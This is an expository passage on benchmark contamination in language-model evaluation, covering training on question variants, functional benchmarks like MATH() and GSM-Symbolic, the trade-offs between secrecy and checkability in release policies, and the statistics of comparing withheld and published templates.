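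Whether training on variants spoils a test depends on what people use the score for. A developer can fairly train on variants of the GSM8K training questions and report the score as a measure of how well the model solves grade-school problems. But that score is poor evidence that the model can solve kinds of problems it hasn't practised. Training on variants of the test questions is worse, because it also makes the score an unreliable measure of how well the model solves grade-school problems in general.

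A developer who has never looked at GSM8K might write a program that generates age puzzles, some with the same structure as Emil's. This is legitimate, and nothing has leaked. But Emil's question and its variants would no longer be unfamiliar to a model trained on those puzzles. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such number-swapped questions may only memorize the solutions. Whether or not this counts as contamination, a researcher who wants to test the model on unfamiliar problems has to leave out Emil's question and its variants.

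Changing the seed doesn't solve the problem. If a developer trains a model on the questions from seeds 1 to 10,000 and tests it on seed 10,001, the questions are new, but the score measures only how well the model has learned that program's problems. Srivastava and colleagues say that a snapshot made with new seeds almost certainly won't have existed before, which is true of its text and numbers, but the rule for the answer stays the same in every snapshot.

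"Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap" suggests that developers could train models to minimize the reasoning gap. If a developer did this with MATH(), the gap would shrink as the model learned the rules behind the 2,060 programs, and it would no longer be evidence of how the model handles new problems. It would be safer to write similar programs for the MATH training questions, train on those, and keep MATH() for the test.

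### Release policies and their costs

Benchmark developers can slow these leaks by keeping something secret, but secrecy makes their work harder to check.

| Policy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish templates and questions | Nothing, although anyone can replace leaked variants | A model can learn the rules |
| Keep the code private and publish new snapshots | The code and future questions | Outsiders can't check the code, and old snapshots gradually reveal the rules |
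| Withhold all the questions | Everything, until the questions reach a developer | Outsiders can't find errors |
| Publish some templates and withhold others | The rules of the withheld templates | Researchers have to write many more templates |

Mirzadeh and colleagues published both their templates and their generated questions. Other researchers could then discover that the variants had larger numbers than the originals, fix ambiguous questions and translate the templates into 15 languages. But any model trained since late 2024 may have the templates and questions in its training data, so a small gap on GSM-Symbolic is weaker evidence of clean data for a new model than for the models in the original study.

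Srivastava and colleagues said that the MATH() code would never be public and promised three new snapshots every quarter. Their paper announces only the first three, and the protection lasts only as long as the team keeps publishing new ones. But keeping to this schedule would slowly reveal the rules in the code, since twelve snapshots a year add up to 48 versions of each question after four years, almost as many as GSM-Symbolic provides for each template. Private code is also hard to check. Readers know that the spinner program produces contradictory questions only because the researchers chose to print its code.

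Withholding every question makes errors even harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the research organization's benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct and planned to publish new scores on a corrected set. Mathematicians outside the project could hardly have caught these errors, because they couldn't see the problems. OpenAI supports the project and also develops models that people compare on the benchmark, so readers have to trust that its involvement gives those models no advantage.

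Testing a closed model on any fixed set of secret questions reveals them to its developer, as it did with GSM1k while that benchmark was private. Withheld templates reduce this problem because researchers can send new instances each time. The developer's servers then receive a few examples of each template instead of the whole test, although many rounds of testing could still reveal the templates' rules.

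Withheld templates also make a fair comparison easier than it was for GSM1k. A team can write 200 templates and publish a random half, so that the two halves are equally hard on average. If a model later does much better on instances of the published half, template contamination is a likely reason.

But with a hundred templates in each half, the team could detect only a large effect. For a model like Phi-3-mini, with 50 variants per template, the difference between the scores on the two halves would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, so a gap of less than seven points could easily be due to chance. Generating more variants per template would hardly reduce the standard error. To halve it, the team would need about four times as many templates.

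Yang and colleagues instead recommend fresh exams that researchers use only once, such as new programming contests. Contest organizers already write and check the problems, and a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist when it was trained. But contests are often small and vary in difficulty from year to year. A contest is also no longer a clean test for models trained after it, and a new problem can still have the same solution as an old one.
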